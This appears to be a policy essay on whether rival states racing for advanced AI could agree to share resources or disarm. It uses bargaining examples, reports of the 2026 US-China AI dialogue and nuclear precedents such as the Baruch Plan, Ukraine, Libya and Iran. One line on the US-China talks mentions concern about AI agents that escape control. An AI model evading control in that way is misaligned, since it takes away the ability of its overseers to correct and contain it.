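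A government that refuses inspection gives its rival useful information, because refusal can count as a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. But the rival still needs a way to respond, so verification is most useful before the monopoly is complete, when the rival can restart its programme or withdraw from the deal. Verification could also make it safer to pay a rival in chips for limited uses, because inspectors could check that nobody used them to train the most advanced models.

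### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rival states may be more willing to make a deal while either could still win. Forethought considers a race between the United States and China in which the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. It assumes that each side values every doubling of its resources equally, the same assumption that made sharing attractive in Bostrom's argument. A state with probability p of winning would then give up its place in the race for a guaranteed 10,000^p units.

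| Leading state's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least its rival would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Both states prefer an even split to the race if the leading state's chance of winning is below about 92 per cent. At 95 per cent, the two sides could still make a deal, but the rival would have to accept less than 3,700.

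If both states wait a year to learn which of them has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the amount left to divide falls from 9,800 to 8,409 whoever is ahead, and the trailing state loses most of its bargaining power. Forethought argues that other people also have reasons to prefer an early deal, because a future with two powers leaves more room for different values than one with a single ruler and lets people compare how the two systems work.

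In the example, a deal remains possible even if both states are very optimistic. If each put its own chance of winning at 90 per cent, each would still accept about 3,980, so their combined demands would be less than 10,000. If they are equally confident, their demands become incompatible only when each puts its chance above about 92 per cent. The example's main weakness is its assumption about preferences. If both governments value resources in direct proportion to the amount, each values an even chance of winning at about 5,000, and a split brings almost no gain apart from avoiding the costs of conflict.

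#### Keeping an early deal

An early agreement still has to hold once one state realises that it could win everything. Forethought mainly proposes that both states grow in proportion, monitor each other and respond to small breaches before they become large.

Suppose each state gets 50 a year under the deal and values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. Keeping the deal for ever is worth 500 to each. A state that cheats gets 100 this year but only 20 a year after the other retaliates, for a total value of 280, so neither cheats. But if one act of cheating brings lasting dominance worth 100 a year, cheating is worth 1,000 and the deal collapses. The deal works only while both sides can see each other's strength and neither can win with a single move. Forethought thinks it could be too fragile, because a state might secretly accumulate the technology it needs to break away.

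The two states could also make a deal for a limited period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would become. Forethought suggests that an early AI deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years. But both sides may race to be stronger when the term ends, and that race could destroy the deal.

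#### The case against fixing terms early

The earlier governments reach an agreement, the less they know about a technology that could change almost everything. They might give away resources whose value they do not understand, follow AI advice they cannot judge, or adopt principles they later reject. An agreement strong enough to restrain a future monopoly may also be too strong for anyone to correct such mistakes.

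Forethought gives the example of 1990s Russia, where the government issued every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. States that understand AI well could similarly buy the future claims of states that do not.

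Forethought proposes several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals. Society could cap the share of anyone's future resources that an early deal can commit, perhaps at 10 per cent. The parties could agree to cancel a deal if a later AI model, chosen by a method they both accept, finds that they seriously misjudged it. They could also settle who owns resources without settling how the owners will use them.

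These safeguards conflict with the purpose of a commitment. If a clause lets a wiser government cancel a bad agreement, a stronger government could also use it to escape a good one. Capping the deal at 10 per cent of future resources would limit the damage from a mistake, but the rival would still have to worry about the other 90 per cent.

Forethought considers resource-sharing between major powers the most promising kind of early deal, but also the least practical. It is unsure whether anyone could enforce such a deal, though it is more hopeful than not. An early agreement that set minimum shares and mutual security but left the rest open to renegotiation would avoid some of the worst mistakes. The minimum share would have to be large enough to protect a state that ended up with no other source of power.

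### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks but are far from an agreement to share or disarm. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline for AI incidents. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reported that Bessent also wanted to discuss misuse of AI by non-state groups and AI agents that escape control. Bessent expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later.

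According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue during the September trade talks. After President Trump met President Xi in Washington later that month, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.)

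On 10 November Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance this dialogue. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

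The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place in the form the White House had announced.

Bessent reported the main result of the talks the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Trump said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald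 Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

An alert channel could prevent an accident from looking like an attack, which would be valuable in a race where each side fears sabotage. The understanding on human control offers much less reassurance to a rival that fears an American monopoly, because a president could personally order an attack on a disarmed rival without violating it. Neither side has explained how it would check whether a person had made a military decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

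Both governments continue to compete. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding would not affect their rivalry and that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

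## What nuclear history shows about payment, force and promises to disarm

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This is the closest historical parallel to a monopoly on advanced AI. American officials offered to give up the bomb under international control, while some generals and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build one. Neither plan went ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the period as a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

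### The Baruch Plan

At meetings in 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Soviet leaders about the bomb project and negotiate before an arms race began. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union caught up in five.

By March 1946 a State Department committee had produced a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It assumed that inspectors alone could not stop states from using civilian nuclear plants to make weapons. An international Atomic Development Authority would therefore own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the agreement collapsed. Each of these countries would still have plants on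 its own territory if others broke the agreement, but a collapse would also leave several states close to a bomb.

President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to negotiate. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted him to defend American interests. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the committee had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch, however, insisted on penalties.

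Baruch presented his version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of that speech, proposes that the Authority own or manage all dangerous activities, and license and inspect the rest. Countries could still do most kinds of research and generate some atomic power under licence, with materials from the Authority. Only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found anyone else running one would know at once it was a violation.

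Baruch's proposed treaty would set penalties in advance for five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. No great power could veto these penalties in the UN Security Council. Baruch thought punishment had to be fast, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might make a bomb within 12 months.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would disarm last. Once the controls were working, it would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the international Authority all its technical knowledge. Baruch said that a country giving up winning weapons "must have more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union could have asked for the same reassurance, since it would be giving up its only chance of getting such weapons.

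### Who should act first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported his terms the same week.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Create the Authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban atomic weapons |
| When existing bombs go | After controls work, with no fixed date | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
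| Penalties | In the treaty, with no veto | In national laws, passed within six months |
| Security Council veto | Does not apply to violations | Stays in all circumstances |

Each order of steps left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. It had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have quit partway through after giving up very little. Inspections might also have revealed targets for American bombers.

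Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and then trust the Soviet Union not to build any. At a private meeting in July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, he said that Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. He also denied that his plan relied on national laws alone, pointing to the Security Council's power to impose sanctions, which the Soviet Union could veto.

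Smaller steps would not have removed the difficulty, because the two sides' concessions were not equally reversible. The United States could rebuild a bomb it had destroyed, but the Soviet Union could not take back the location of a uranium mine once it had revealed it.

*Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) describes a secret analysis by the physicist Richard Tolman, written in October 1946, of a halt in bomb production during the talks. A halt might have been a useful first step, but Tolman warned that if the United States made much of stopping and later started again, it would seriously damage international relations. The same month, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide of Baruch's, that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference. Lindsay concluded that a halt would not persuade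 Moscow to accept inspection.

Much of the public argument concerned the veto instead. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's demand unrealistic. Critics in Washington thought the demand unimportant, because if a great power broke the treaty, a veto could not stop the others from going to war.

Ten members of the Commission voted for the plan on 30 December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, called the veto over punishments the only major disagreement and noted that Gromyko accepted majority decisions in the daily work of inspection. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. By early 1947 the plan had failed, although token debate continued into 1948.

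### Whether a deal was possible

The apparent agreement on inspection was probably misleading. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, shows that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council in November 1946, after the Americans criticised the Soviet plan for having none. But he had already started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either.

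Gromyko recalled these events long afterwards, but the crash programme supports his account and is consistent with Spaniel's theory that Soviet leaders built the bomb while American threats were weak.

The US government had doubts too. A 1946 paper in the State Department's published records identified no realistic inspection system, though it urged the government to keep looking for one. Zaidi and Dafoe think any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have seemed to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. They conclude that better negotiators would probably not have saved the plan, and that it could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two sides had been equal in military strength.

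The American offer was also a poor buy-off. The Soviet Union would have received a share of the civilian benefits of atomic energy, whose value nobody yet knew, but would have had no independent means of defending itself if the agreement failed.

### The case for preventive war

Senior air force generals, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. So did several well-known writers. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

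The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was close to pacifism, also supported at least threatening war. A listener recalled him arguing that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that a far more destructive war would eventually follow, and that America therefore had to attack while it alone had atomic weapons. This is the same reasoning as in Fearon's account of preventive war, except that here the state with the monopoly feared decline.

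Military officers often described such an attack as defence. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a report, written mainly by General Orvil Anderson, which argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building forces intended to destroy the United States. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and prepare to strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these passages for the president and agreed that he should consider the change. A government that adopted such a definition could treat a rival's AI programme as an act of war.

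### Why Washington rejected it

Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". The public had just been through a world war and wanted its soldiers home, and some officials thought a surprise attack went against American principles. When Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the air force chief of staff removed him from his post. The government also disowned a speech that August in which the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

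An attack might also have failed. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and faced problems assembling and delivering them. It did not know where many of the important Soviet sites were. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It concluded that the attacks would probably not break the population's will and might strengthen it.

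Even without atomic weapons, the Soviet Union could have retaliated by occupying Western Europe, probably for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that war would have killed millions of Soviets, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in countries allied with the United States, and tens of thousands of Americans in combat. In Fearon's model, the leading state therefore faced a high cost of war.

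American officials also believed they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union didn't have enough good uranium ore or the technology to use poor ore quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that accurate intelligence about Soviet progress could have made a strike more likely. Ignorance may therefore have helped to keep the peace, which is a reason to doubt that openness about AI would do so.

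Support for preventive war grew after the Soviet test, when an attack was becoming more dangerous. Gentile also warns against attributing the earlier restraint to a policy of deterrence. Truman later described the period as one of deterrence, but military plans between 1945 and 1950 aimed mainly at winning a war by destroying Soviet industry.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, persuaded many states to accept a bargain like the one the Soviet Union had rejected in the Baruch Plan. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, members cooperate on civilian nuclear technology, and all of them promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

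The promise of civilian help was fairly easy to believe, because suppliers made money from selling reactors and fuel, and a customer would notice if deliveries stopped. But the help could be misused. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The promise to disarm had no deadline, no inspectors and no penalty. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, largely because the Cold War ended, but none of the five powers has disarmed. China is enlarging its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

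States without nuclear weapons had some leverage at first, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's original term was only 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for further commitments, including one to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not come into force. The states without weapons now have little leverage except the threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

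Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. The treaty's promises don't fully explain this success, because West Germany and Japan also had American protection and many smaller members had no plans for a bomb anyway. Still, the treaty's record suggests that states may accept a lasting inequality if they receive regular benefits and do not expect the stronger side to attack them, though a rival facing an AI monopoly might not feel safe from attack.

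### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily use the warheads. Ukraine might have gained control of them in time, but this would have been expensive and might have provoked Russia to attack first.

Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory under two agreements that worked very differently. In one, it agreed with Russia and the United States in January 1994 to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations. The United States also paid to help dismantle the missiles. The warheads and fuel were exchanged in steps, starting with at least 200 warheads and 100 tonnes of uranium fuel over ten months, so each side could stop if the other failed to deliver. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

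The Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 covered Ukraine's security after it gave up its nuclear weapons. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. But the memorandum named no penalty for breaking these promises. It required the signatories to consult if questions arose, and to seek help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

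Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and weapons for Ukraine, although the Budapest Memorandum did not require either. Ukraine could not recover the warheads it had given up in the 1990s.

Nobody can know whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the invasion of Ukraine, and keeping them might have led to sanctions or an earlier war. But both sides carried out the exchange of fuel for warheads because each had something to withhold at every step. Once the warheads were gone, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke its promise. A rival developer that had handed over its last AI chips would be in the same position.

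### Libya

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to end Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. Their offer came with pressure. The United States had invaded Iraq that March, and in October Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

Each side could easily check whether the other had met the immediate terms. American and British teams removed nuclear equipment from Libya within months, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Gaddafi also gave up less than it might seem, because many of his centrifuges were still in crates and Libya was probably years from a bomb.

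Gaddafi received no formal American guarantee that his government would survive. When an uprising began in 2011, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO bombed his army. Rebels killed him that October. Most of the Western leaders who intervened had not made the 2003 bargain, and they were reacting to a crisis that nobody had foreseen then. A promise that was sincere when made would not have protected him, as in Patell and Guest's type shift problem.

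North Korea's foreign ministry said in 2011 that the 2003 bargain with Libya had been a way to disarm the country before attacking it. The ministry was unfair about what Western leaders intended at the time, but it was reasonable to warn that a state that disarms may be attacked later. If a leading state attacks one rival that has disarmed, it may have to offer the next rival much more to disarm.

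### Iran

In 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for relief from sanctions, it removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted close inspection. American officials estimated that under the agreement Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before it.

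IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits. The American promise was weaker because it rested mostly on presidential authority, so the next president could withdraw it. The penalties were also unequal, because the other side had a procedure to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, while Iran's main response to an American breach was to restart the activities it had given up.

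President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about another year and then exceeded them in stages. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, fairly close to the roughly 90 per cent usually used in weapons. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

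Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, shortly before another planned round of talks between Washington and Tehran. The United States then bombed three nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. In response to the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where its enriched uranium was.

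The United States went to war with Iran again in 2026. A second campaign within a year suggests that the 2025 strikes had not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, though the governments involved also had other aims. It is too early to say whether the second campaign will end the programme or persuade Iran to hide it better. Either way, American offers will be harder to trust, because Iran kept an agreement that the United States abandoned and later came under attack while negotiating another.

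### Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor

Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq provides a longer record of a strike's effects. On 7 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

Saddam Hussein then started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which needed no reactor. It grew from a few hundred staff to several thousand. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the main nuclear research site but did not discover the secret work, some of which took place in nearby buildings. Inspectors with unusually wide powers uncovered and dismantled the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

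Defenders of the attack argue that Iraq might otherwise have had plutonium weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, that French technicians and inspectors would have been watching it, and that the attack made Iraq commit to a weapons effort it had been hesitant about. Both views are partly right, since the strike closed one route to a bomb, but Iraq afterwards put far more people and money into another that outsiders could not see.

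Military defeat and years of inspections ended Iraq's nuclear programme, rather than the air strike. American leaders still did not believe it was over, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed. The invasion is an example of the mistaken attack in Bas and Coe's model.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

These cases involved disputes over who acts first, changes of leader and hidden rebuilding. Such problems had little to do with nuclear technology, and all of them could arise in a race for AI. Other lessons depend on the physics and economics of the bomb.

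**Fissile material is scarce and detectable.** Building a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only specialised plants can make. The Baruch Plan could therefore begin with control of uranium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but factories produce them in large numbers for ordinary businesses, and copying a trained model doesn't require new chips. Zaidi and Dafoe also think governments can control nuclear supplies with much less disruption to industry.

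Nuclear weapons earn no income, and a state that gives them up can keep its power stations. Even so, the 1946 government paper warned that any country producing atomic energy for industry would be only a short step from a bomb. Civilian and military uses overlap far more in AI, so a rival would need more compensation than most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty received. Limits on AI would also fall mainly on private companies, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research.

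**America's atomic lead did not compound.** The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, but owning more bombs did not speed up research on later ones or stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Additional nuclear weapons also add less and less security once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value would similarly level off.

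That third difference makes American restraint in the 1940s less reassuring. The United States held back partly because it could not win easily, but a state whose AI lead was growing every month might. Stalin could also reject the Baruch Plan because he expected to catch up. An AI rival that expected to fall permanently behind might accept worse terms or attack sooner.

The political setting was different too. Pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown people what the bomb could do, and the world had just come through a catastrophic war. Governments may have to negotiate over AI before a comparable disaster has persuaded them that the danger is real.

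### Why these cases give no success rates

People remember the bargains with Ukraine, Libya and Iran because they ended badly, so these cases don't show that buy-offs usually fail. Kazakhstan and Belarus also gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory and received similar assurances in Budapest, and Russia has not invaded either. Air strikes don't always turn out as they did in Iraq, either. Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and no comparable Syrian programme is known to have followed.

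Even a random sample of four deals would be too small for a useful estimate of the success rate. If one of the four had succeeded, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 per cent to 81 per cent.

The analyst would also have to decide what counts as success. The United States wanted Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons and Libya to give up its weapons programme, and both did. Ukraine wanted secure borders and Gaddafi wanted to stay in power, and neither got what they wanted. A government planning to buy out an AI rival could find these cases encouraging, while the rival could see them as a reason to refuse.
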